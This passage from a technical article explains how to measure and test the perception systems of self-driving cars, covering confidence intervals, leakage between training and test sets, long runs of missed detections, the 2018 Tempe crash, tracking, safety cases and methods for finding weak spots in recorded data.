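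The formula above does not apply to mean average precision, which is not a simple average over frames. Block bootstrapping, which resamples whole scenes, does work. From a test set of 1,000 scenes, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score using all the frames of each drawn scene, then repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. *CGOcc* (2026), which predicts what occupies each small cell of space around a car, did this 1,000 times with 150 scenes. It notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling scenes, with the model and thresholds fixed. Retraining the network from another random start could change the score by more.

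Two models tested on the same scenes need a paired comparison, in which each resample uses the same scenes for both. Scenes that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the chance variation cancels. If each model's score has a margin of ±0.6 points, treating the scores as unrelated gives their difference a margin of about ±0.9 points, but if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the paired margin is less than ±0.3. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) used 2,000 paired resamples to establish a gain of only 1.1 points on nuScenes, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.6. Even with pairing, some rankings remain uncertain. PlanContext compared 23 models with 10,000 resamples, and the interval for the difference between adjacent models included zero for every pair from second place to seventh.

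Clustered standard errors and resampling both need many scenes, none of which dominates. With 19 recordings, one unusual recording can shift the whole interval. Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, a variant that keeps every cluster but randomly flips the sign of its deviation. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports that, with few clusters, this method appears to be valid only if the clusters are rather similar to each other. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that it can fail however many clusters there are, if a few enormous clusters keep turning up and the variance of the cluster totals is infinite. The variance in a test set is always finite, but one traffic jam can contain more labelled cars than a hundred scenes of open road. A simple check is to leave out the largest scene and see how far the score moves.

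Resampling also goes wrong when failures are very rare. If all the failures in 1,000 scenes come from one scene, about 37 per cent of the resamples will omit that scene and show a perfect score.

### When the test finds no failures

If a test records no failures, every resample has none either, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0, even though the true rate may be higher. The rule of three gives a usable upper bound. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound. The approximation is good when *n* is above about 30.

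Suppose a detector finds the stopped school bus in each of 300 encounters. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. If each encounter lasts 80 frames, treating all 24,000 frames as independent would give a bound of 0.0125 per cent, which is 80 times too low. Even the 300 encounters should not be counted as independent if the car passed the same parked bus each time in the same light.

The rule also works within a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 40 of the 300 encounters were in low sun, the upper bound on the failure rate in low sun is 7.5 per cent, even with no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises drug reviewers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The same caution applies to perception, because a test whose labels come from a second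 detector will record no failure when both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

Proving a very low failure rate this way takes an enormous amount of data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined whether adding a second perception system could reduce the amount needed, since the car is in trouble only when both systems fail. If each fails on a share *p* of frames and their failures have a correlation of *r*, both fail on *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) of frames. When *p* is much smaller than *r*, this is roughly *rp*, so the second system cuts the failure rate only by a factor of 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.01, a correlation so weak that the paper calls it rare in nature, that factor is 100. Showing better-than-human performance would still take at least 36.9 billion frames, or about 117 years of recording at ten frames a second.

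### What an average can hide

A large random test set can lack a rare condition. If a condition occurs in one scene in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random scenes contain no example of it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. It takes about 3,000 scenes to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

The 37 per cent chance of missing the condition assumes that scenes are drawn independently. In real collections, the chance is often higher. Suppose freezing fog occurs on one day in 1,000 and lasts all day. If the 1,000 scenes come from 40 days, the chance of missing it is 96 per cent.

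Engineers learn little from a single example of a rare condition. If one scene in 1,000 is foggy and the system fails throughout it, the overall error rate rises by 0.1 points, well within the margin of ±0.6. At that rate, engineers would need about 30,000 random scenes to get 30 foggy ones, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate in fog, so they usually have to search for rare conditions instead of relying on random sampling.

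One rare condition may not matter much, but there are many of them. If 100 conditions each occur in one scene in 1,000 and never overlap, a random test set of 1,000 scenes will miss about 37 of them. Those 37 make up 3.7 per cent of the scenes the system will meet in use, and the test score doesn't measure how it performs under those conditions.

### Leakage between training and test data

Error bars estimate how much a score would vary by chance if different scenes had landed in the test set. They do not correct for overlap between the test set and the training data, so a score inflated by that overlap can still have very narrow error bars.

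*Localization Is All You Evaluate*, the lane-mapping study, provides the clearest measurements. Its clean split separates training and test data by area, which leaves only 1.1 per cent of nuScenes test samples within five metres of a training sample. On Argoverse 2, which started with less overlap, the share fell from 41.9 per cent to zero. The researchers also made a harder split that holds out other cities or, for nuScenes, other districts of Singapore. They retrained the networks for every split. The scores below are mAP on a 100-point scale.

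| Network and dataset | Original split | New streets, same cities | Other cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet, nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet, Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

New streets are harder than familiar ones even for a network that memorizes nothing, so the drop alone does not prove memorization. Two further results are strong evidence of it. A network trained on the original split drew a side road that no camera image showed, and the same network trained on the clean split did not. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives also raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the clean one. The extra frames had helped the network memorize those streets in more detail without teaching it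 much about streets in general.

The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, which is reassuring if the goal is only to pick the best one. Conclusions about their design held up less well. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task raised its nuScenes score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original split, but the researchers found no significant benefit on the clean split.

Babu and colleagues proposed a way to test an inherited split that an engineer does not trust. The engineer copies a tenth of the test images into the training set, retrains, and then does the same with a fifth. If the score rises by less than 5 per cent at either step, relative to the step before, the split probably leaked already. The Volvo score rose by 22.4 and then 14.1 per cent, and the KITTI score by only 0.5 and 1.2. The KITTI detector therefore gained little from training on test images, but its score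 was already high, so the small rise could also mean that the test is easy. Comparing images directly takes less work and is more convincing. With a looser threshold for similarity, the researchers found 47 similar pairs of training and test images in the Volvo data and more than 27,000 in KITTI.

### Splitting by scene, date or place

The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) relays advice to separate training and test data in both space and time. Separation in space tests something different from separation in time.

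| Split | What can still appear on both sides | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Nearly identical images | Performance on scenes the model has already seen |
| Whole scenes or drives | The same streets, and often the same day's weather | Performance on new drives through familiar streets |
| Date, with later days for testing | The same streets | Performance next month in the same area, with new roadworks and a new season |
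| Place | The same cities, seasons and cameras | Performance on new streets in familiar cities |
| City | The same cameras, and sometimes the same season | Performance after a move to a new city |

Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, compared three ways of splitting data from 23 scenes of an animated film. The task was to separate the colour of each surface from the light falling on it, and the score was a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. A random split by frame gave 17.65 decibels, a split by time 17.28 and a split by scene 16.16. Splitting by time therefore removed only a quarter of the inflation in the frame-split score. The gap of about 1.5 decibels between the frame and scene splits means that squared error was roughly 40 per cent larger on new scenes. Animated film is very different from road footage, but the mechanism is the same, and the gap appeared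 with all three networks Woo tried.

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the model's task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reviewed 128 datasets of time series, such as muscle signals from people's hands, and found that 41 had test sets that were not independent of the training data. Under its rule, a model that has to recognize a stranger's grasp needs a test on people absent from training, whereas a model that has to identify a known person needs a test on new recordings of people in the training data. By the same rule, a shuttle on a fixed loop needs a split by date, and a company expanding to a new city needs a split by city.

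A stricter split makes the score more relevant but also less certain, because it leaves fewer independent units. Woo's split by scene left about five scenes for testing, and the standard deviation of the light-estimation score across training runs was about 1.4 to 1.6 decibels, compared with 0.4 or less under the random split. In the mapping study, MapTRv2 scored 40.5, 48.8 and 47.2 on three choices of held-out cities in Argoverse 2. The dataset covers only six cities, so it can give at most a rough idea of how the network would perform in a new city.

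## When errors last for many frames

An error rate counts missed frames without regard to their order. At ten frames a second, a car can usually cope with missing a pedestrian in one frame, because a pedestrian detected a tenth of a second ago cannot have gone far. If it misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, it has no new information about their position for a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres.

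Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that after each miss the chance of another is 0.9. The chance of missing the same ten frames is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 per cent. (To keep the overall rate at 10 per cent, a miss must follow a detection only about once in 90 frames.)

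Both detectors have a recall of 90 per cent, so a table of test results would not distinguish them. In an hour of video with a pedestrian always in view, the first detector would have about 3,240 gaps in detection, nearly all one or two frames long. A gap of a second or more would occur about once in 35 years of such video. The second detector would have only 360 gaps, but they would last ten frames on average, and about 140 of them would last at least a second. To see the difference, engineers have to keep the test frames in order and record how long each gap lasts.

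### Gap length and collisions in simulation

Whether a gap causes a collision depends on what the rest of the car does in the meantime. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues studied this in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) by running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They replaced Apollo's perception with the true positions of nearby objects plus deliberate errors, so they could vary one kind of error at a time.

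In the first tests, the car caught up with another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The vehicle ahead switched at random between visible and invisible, much as in the example above. One setting controlled the share of time it was visible, and another controlled the average time it stayed in each state, up to ten seconds. The researchers ran each experiment at least 30 times.

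More frequent detection prevented more collisions up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent, above which the success rate was flat. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it seldom received the position of the vehicle ahead, as long as the gaps were short enough.

In the tests with a crossing pedestrian, the simulated perception detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the link with the previous frame and reported a new object. A new object has no past positions, so Apollo could not estimate its speed. As the chance of losing the link approached 0.5, Apollo failed to predict that the pedestrian would step into its path and did not brake. An occasional position is enough for a vehicle straight ahead, because it is in the way whatever its speed. For a person approaching from the side, the car needs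 several linked frames, which a detector with perfect recall can still fail to provide.

In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so its planning was at fault. All the errors in the study were artificial. The 75 per cent threshold would probably be different for another driving system, but the distinction between how often errors occur and how long they last should apply more widely.

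### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Piazzoni and colleagues designed the broken-link test to imitate a real crash. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for more than a year.

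Uber's self-driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings presented to the NTSB and quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News. Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks* lists the labels the system gave her, in order: vehicle, other, vehicle, other, bicycle, other, bicycle.

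The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software predicted an object's path partly from its label and stopped using the object's earlier positions when the label changed. Each change therefore discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

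The system did not identify Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). Its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, and the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. By Uber's own estimate, reported in Fortune (2019), its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is roughly right, the sensors had supplied enough information to brake earlier, but the software lost it by treating one person as a series of different objects.

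### How tracking and smoothing combine frames

Most perception systems link frames with a tracker. For each object, the tracker keeps an identity, a position and an estimated speed. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts each object's current position, commonly with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement according to how uncertain each one is. It then matches the predictions to the new detections. A detection with no match starts a tentative track, which the tracker confirms if further detections follow. If an existing track has no match, the tracker continues it on prediction alone for a set number of frames, then deletes it if it still has no match.

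A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, but only for an object that the detector has already found. If the detector misses a pedestrian from the moment they come into view, there is no track to continue. Tracking can also prolong an error. Once a false detection has lasted long enough to become a confirmed track, the tracker keeps it for a while after the detector stops reporting it.

Smoothing labels over several frames removes flicker, in which a label changes briefly and changes back, but leaves long errors almost untouched. Suppose a classifier gives a road sign the same wrong label in 10 per cent of frames, and the system outputs whichever label has the majority among the last five frames. If the errors are independent, the output is wrong in about 0.9 per cent of frames. If each error has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the output is still wrong in about 9.8 per cent.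 A longer window would remove some of the longer errors, but the system would respond more slowly when the scene really changes.

### A traffic-sign reader on real roads

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how much such methods help on real video. They built a traffic-sign reader on a computer small enough to fit on a dashboard. Its detector runs on every third frame, a tracker links the detections, and a classifier assigns each sign to one of 41 types.

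For each sign, the system keeps the last five labels and the classifier's confidence in each. It outputs the most frequent label and locks it once that label appears at least three times with a high enough average confidence. Another label can replace the locked one only if it also appears at least three times and its average confidence is higher by a set margin. The margin prevents flicker, but it can also keep a wrong label locked after the classifier starts giving the right one, if the classifier's confidence in the right label is no higher than it was in the wrong one.

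With no memory of earlier frames, the system located and labelled 64.75 per cent of signs correctly. The researchers then tested voting and locking separately and together.

| How the system combined labels | Accuracy | Consecutive outputs in which the label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Voting only | 65.17% | 2.23% |
| Locking on confidence only | 62.64% | 1.24% |
| Voting and locking | 75.33% | 0.69% |

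Locking without voting produced steadier labels than voting did, but it was less accurate than using no memory at all, because the system kept the first confident label even when it was wrong. Judged on steadiness alone, locking would have looked better than voting. Combining the two gained 10.58 points over no memory. These scores come from one night-time video of dense city traffic in which the same signs appear in many frames, so the effective sample size is far below the 53,231 labelled sign instances, and the gain could be quite different on another road.

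The method also gave mixed results on another detector. When the researchers added their tracking, voting and filtering rules to YOLO-TS, an existing sign reader, its average precision across sign types rose from 58.58 to 67.49 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 72.90 to 66.98 per cent. Part of the drop came from the tracker, which withheld 7.4 per cent of YOLO-TS's detections, mostly uncertain ones in tracks it had not yet confirmed. Another rule changed the label of small signs from "advertisement" to "unknown", which affected 13.4 per cent of the boxes.

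Two other videos show errors that smoothing cannot fix. On rural roads without street lighting, the detector's mAP fell to 56.60 on a 100-point scale, compared with 73.12 in dense traffic, mainly because it failed to find signs, and smoothing cannot correct the label of a sign that was never detected. On signs that looked unfamiliar or were not among the 41 types, accuracy was only 37.05 per cent. Mishra and colleagues describe the main failure there as confident misclassification, in which case voting across frames would keep the wrong label.

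Running the detector on every third frame gave a slightly better F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than running it on every frame, 80.54 compared with 78.30. One likely reason is that five labels spread over 13 frames resemble each other less than five in a row, so each adds more evidence to the vote. At longer intervals, the tracker lost objects between detections, and the score fell to 28.51 when the detector ran on every 30th frame.

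The researchers also drove with the system running for 55 minutes over 26 kilometres. At the top speed of 71 kilometres an hour, the car covered about four metres between runs of the detector. The system had time to collect five labels for a sign that was visible for two or three seconds, but some signs were visible too briefly for it to settle on a label.

### Still images, video and near-identical frames

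Before testing their own system, Mishra and colleagues compared three existing sign readers on still images and on video. From stills to video, mAP fell from 90.00 to 60.50 for YOLO-LLTS, from 90.82 to 70.48 for YOLO-TS, and from 94.46 to 65.73 for LENS-Net. The stills came from the same recordings as the videos, so the place and camera were the same, but the people who compiled the stills had discarded frames with severe glare or blur. Those frames may explain much of the drop. Training on stills from the test recordings is also a form of leakage, which could make the video scores too high.

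An earlier study, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), tested whether flicker alone was a problem. The researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Reviewers discarded any neighbouring frame in which the object, background or blur had changed noticeably. The researchers first scored 45 classifiers on the chosen frames, then scored each group by its worst frame.

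Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, mAP fell by a median of 14 points, and the detectors made mistakes in both the position and the class of objects. Training on images with added noise, blur or compression did not substantially reduce the drop.

Scoring by the worst frame is strict, however. A classifier that got 1 per cent of frames wrong at random would get all 21 frames right in only 81 per cent of groups. The drops therefore show that the classifiers often get one image right and a nearly identical one wrong, but not that they were wrong for a large part of each clip. Voting handles errors confined to a single frame well.

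The classifiers in that study were convolutional networks, the standard design of the time. The more accurate ones generally did better on the worst frames too, so later models have probably improved on those scores. But the difference between first and worst frame shrank little with accuracy, from 15.1 points for a medium-sized network trained on video frames to 14.6 for a larger one. LENS-Net, which builds on CLIP, a newer kind of model trained to match images with text, still lost almost 29 points between stills and video. That loss includes the effects of blur and glare, so it is only weak evidence about flicker, but it shows that a newer model can still score far better on selected stills than on a full stream.

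### From missed frames to crashes

A company that wants to show its car is safe needs to connect frame errors to crashes. It makes the connection in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a method that starts from a dangerous situation and works out which sequence of perception errors would turn it into a crash. The probability of a crash of that kind is the product of three factors:

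P(crash | situation and error sequence) × P(error sequence | situation) × P(situation)

In a worked example by Salay and colleagues, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour and brakes gently. If the detector misses the vehicle for long enough, the car stops braking and may accelerate. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash is 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. The car's tracker keeps an object through eight missed frames and drops it at the ninth, so they conclude that a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of the about 55 in the approach.

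If each frame has an independent chance *p* of a miss, the chance of 14 or more misses is

Σ C(55, *l*) *pˡ*(1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from *l* = 14 to 55,

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames out of 55. To estimate *p*, the researchers tested a lidar detector on KITTI frames with a car ahead. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as a separate condition.

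| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of the combined bound, though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their bound is high because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames, so the easiest way to improve the safety case would be to collect more. The combined bound, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is about one dangerous error sequence in 10,000 approaches. The researchers assume one approach every 500 metres, so this allows up to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. This is a cautious limit rather than a forecast, because it counts every sequence of 14 misses as a crash, including many that the tracker would bridge.

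Assuming that misses are independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose that one stopped vehicle in 1,000 has an unusual shape and the detector misses it in every frame. The average miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that for an unusual car, one miss probably means that all later frames will be misses too, and that a reflective surface would cause repeated errors in the same way. Their method allows a different formula for each condition, so it could keep the binomial sum for typical cars and use a formula based on whole encounters for unusual ones. However, it is hard to know in advance which cars are unusual to the detector.

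### When a second sensor fails at the same time

Engineers often add a second sensor or network to catch what the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of frames and, after a miss, each has a 0.9 chance of missing the next frame too. If their gaps in detection are independent, the chance that both miss a given run of ten frames is about 0.15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for one detector. The second detector then makes gaps both rarer and shorter. It adds little if the same condition causes both detectors' gaps, such as thick fog affecting both a camera and a lidar.

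Extra sensors cannot correct a fault in a later step that they all share. The Tempe car combined radar, lidar and camera data into one estimate, and the failure came in the labelling and path prediction that followed.

Measured error correlations between networks are high. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Changing the network design or random starting point had almost no effect on the correlation. To imitate different sensors, five networks were shown the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, and the average correlation fell to about 0.24.

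When failures are rare, adding a second network would cut the failure rate by less than half at a correlation of 0.58, and to about a quarter at 0.24. Results on tiny images of letters and digits are weak evidence about cameras and lidars on a road, which may fail for more varied reasons, but they do show that training networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

The same study used these ideas to estimate how much labelled data would be needed to prove that automated perception is safer than human drivers. Its most favourable estimate for a single system starts from German traffic deaths in 2019 and multiplies the number of frames required at each step.

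| Assumption in the most favourable case | Frames needed so far |
|---|---|
| Human drivers cause one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, and one labelled frame every 10 metres is enough | 25 billion |
| The test records no fatal accident, and the result must hold with 95% confidence (×3) | 75 billion |
| The car must be ten times safer than a human driver (×10) | 750 billion |
| Perception may account for half of the remaining risk (×2) | 1.5 trillion |

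Labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's yearly economic output at the time, even at five minutes a frame and the minimum wage. Under the least favourable assumptions, the number of frames is about 15,000 times higher. The researchers acknowledge that several of their inputs are guesses. The estimate also treats frames 10 metres apart as nearly independent, which is generous because fog or a wet road can last for kilometres.

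Two independent systems would reduce the most favourable figure to 52.2 million frames, because engineers could test each system against a much looser target. With a correlation of only 0.01, the figure rises to the 36.9 billion mentioned earlier, about 700 times as many. A third system would reduce the figure to 1.54 million frames if all three were independent, but only to about 5 billion with correlations of 0.01.

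The researchers calculated that proving the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller test would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation were zero. Engineers can instead look for specific conditions in which both systems fail, which takes far less data than proving that there are none.

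## Finding weak spots in recorded data

A fleet records far more video than anyone can label, and in most of it the perception system works well. To find the conditions under which it often fails, an engineer can take these steps in order:

1. Collect suspected failures, using signs of error that need no labels.
2. Merge the flagged frames into encounters.
3. Group the encounters by condition.
4. Rank the groups by how common the condition is and how much harm a failure could do.
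5. Confirm the highest-ranked groups on fresh scenes from other days and places.

### Missed cars that leave a trace

If a detector finds a car in frames 1 to 20 and again from frame 26, the car was almost certainly there in frames 21 to 25 too. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) uses gaps like this to find missed cars in unlabelled video. Its tracker follows a patch of the image from frame to frame without needing to recognize it as a car. The method flags a possible miss where the tracker predicts a car but no detection overlaps the predicted box by at least half.

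They also compared the two images from a stereo camera. A program works out how far each part of the scene shifts between the right image and the left, then moves each detection in the right image to the matching place in the left. If the detector found nothing there, the method again flags a possible miss.

Many flags are false alarms, because the tracker can drift off its car and a car that one camera sees may be hidden from the other. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate real misses from false alarms, using features such as the suspected miss's size, position and overlap with other detections. They trained the detectors, the tracker and the classifier on images from a video game, where the true position of every car is known, and tested them on real KITTI recordings. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if every real miss ranks above every false alarm.

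| Detector | Track gaps, all flags | Track gaps, with classifier | Stereo, all flags | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (weakest) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC (strongest) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Both signs are worth using because they mostly reveal different misses. For RRC, track gaps gave 1,335 predicted misses and stereo disagreement gave 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets.

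The main limit is that an object the detector never finds in either image leaves no inconsistency, because there is no track to break and no detection to move across. Such misses don't lower the scores in the table, because the scores cover only suspected misses. An average precision of 0.94 therefore does not mean that the method found 94 per cent of the missed cars, and it is most likely to overlook the longest misses. If the detector finds a car late, an engineer with a recording can run the tracker backwards from the first detection. For cars it never finds, the engineer needs another sensor or a random sample of scenes that people have labelled in full.

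Ramanagopal and colleagues also mapped the flagged misses. On drives through Oxford, several intersections had about twice as many misses per frame as others that looked similar. On KITTI, they used distance measurements to place each missed car in its lane. Maps like these can help people decide where to look, since many causes of error stay in one place. But the Oxford recordings came from only six drives. The map also counted misses frame by frame, so one parked car missed repeatedly while the recording car waited at a red light could make an intersection look bad.

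### Rules that the output should not break

Engineers often know what an error looks like even when they have no correct answer to compare with. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, used this knowledge to write model assertions, short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score when something looks wrong. One assertion flags an object that vanishes and reappears within a set time. For each assertion, the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen examples that it had flagged.

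| Rule | What it flags | Flagged examples with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes and soon reappears | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The lidar detector reports a vehicle where the camera detector reports none | 98% |

None of the rules took more than 60 lines of code. The precision figures are encouraging but rough. By the rule of three, 50 correct flags out of 50 are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6 per cent. The flicker and appear rules also ran on video from a single street camera, so the examples were probably not independent. Precision measures only how many of a rule's flags are correct, so a rule with perfect precision could still miss most errors.

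Such rules are useful because they don't depend on the model's own confidence. Some errors that Kang and colleagues found had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so an engineer who reviewed only uncertain detections would have missed them. But the rules need enough frames. The researchers could not use the flicker rule on nuScenes, which they had at only two frames a second, because a vehicle can move too far between frames. An engineer who plans to search for flicker should therefore keep recordings at the full frame rate.

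False detections are easier to collect. As Ramanagopal and colleagues point out, test drivers notice them because the car brakes or swerves for nothing.

### From flagged frames to encounters

These methods output a list of frames. The next step is to merge flags that belong to the same object, mostly by using track identity. Flags on one track form one encounter, and so do flags on two tracks if the second starts within a second or two of the first and in about the same place.

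Suppose a log has 1,000 flagged frames. Of these, 600 show one white van parked beside a traffic jam, and the other 400 show 50 different cyclists for eight frames each. The van accounts for 60 per cent of the flagged frames but only one of the 51 encounters. The engineer should record the place and date of each encounter, because ten cars that pass the same van in one afternoon do not provide ten independent cases.

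An encounter also needs its own definition of failure. An engineer might count a pedestrian as missed if the system loses them for half a second or more while they are close enough to matter.

The engineer also needs records of successful encounters. Finding that 70 per cent of missed pedestrians wore dark clothes means little if 70 per cent of all pedestrians did. A random sample of all encounters, most of them successes, gives the denominator for each failure rate.

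### Grouping images without a list of conditions

Some conditions are already in the log, such as the time, the speed and whether the wipers were on. Others are visible only in the images. Slice discovery is a family of methods that search the images for groups with high error rates. *Domino*, a method from 2022, is typical, and *CASPER* (2026) and *CB-SLICE* (2026) both summarize how it works:

1. Embed the examples. A network such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. CLIP also embeds text, and places a phrase near the images that it describes.
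2. Cluster the embeddings. A statistical model groups examples that have similar embeddings and similar errors, so some clusters contain images that look alike and that the system mostly gets wrong.
3. Describe each cluster. The program compares the cluster's typical embedding with those of many candidate phrases and picks the closest phrase.

A convincing cluster can still be misleading. In a test on celebrity photographs, Gannamaneni and colleagues knew the true weak groups because people had annotated every photograph. The classifier was supposed to recognize each image as a person, but it often labelled people in hats as objects. Domino's top cluster contained 64 per cent of the classifier's misses but overlapped little with any of the five weakest groups. The cluster was little more than a collection of errors, and its description was too general to explain them.

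In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people could draw correct conclusions from such clusters. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 images from a large photo collection and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were images chosen at random from the model's errors. The researchers then found other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

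| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was clearly better than randomly chosen misses. A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because a method that looks for errors may select, for example, the stop signs in snow that the model missed and leave out the many that it found. "Stop signs in snow" then describes the group perfectly, even though the model has no particular trouble with snow.

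Three students also described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The model in the study is old and small, but better detectors would not remove this problem, because it comes from how people interpret a selected set of images. An engineer should treat a description as a guess to test on images that the search did not select.

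### Starting from named conditions

Gannamaneni and colleagues choose the descriptions first, so they don't have to describe a cluster afterwards. They take attributes from the operational design domain, such as occlusion and clothing colour, and use CLIP to tag each pedestrian with them. A search program then calculates the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes. They tested three published models this way, excluding pedestrians who were very small in the image. The table shows the worst of the five top-ranked groups for each model.

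| Test data | Share of pedestrians in the group | Estimated error rate in the group | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving) | 14% | 22% | 6% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 9% | 10% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 8% | 100% | 54% |

Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour repeatedly defined the weak groups in the two driving datasets. Age was a significant factor on the railway images. The rates for these groups are estimates because CLIP's tags are often wrong. In samples of 60 images, only 42 to 69 per cent of the pedestrians tagged as young were young.

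Wrong tags usually make a weakness look smaller, because they mix people from inside and outside the group. Let *a* be the share of tagged pedestrians who really have the attribute, and *b* the share of untagged ones who really lack it. If the error rate is *t* among tagged pedestrians and *u* among untagged ones, the true rate for the attribute is

(*bt* − (1 − *a*)*u*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.95, and the detector misses 28.9 per cent of pedestrians tagged "low sun" and 4.85 per cent of the rest. The formula then gives a true miss rate of 40 per cent in low sun. On the celebrity photographs, the correction raised the estimated error rate for women in hats from 38 to 61 per cent, much closer to the true rate of 69 per cent.

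The formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is doubtful because a dim, blurred pedestrian can cause errors in both. The method also can't find a condition that isn't on the list.

### Asking a language model what might go wrong

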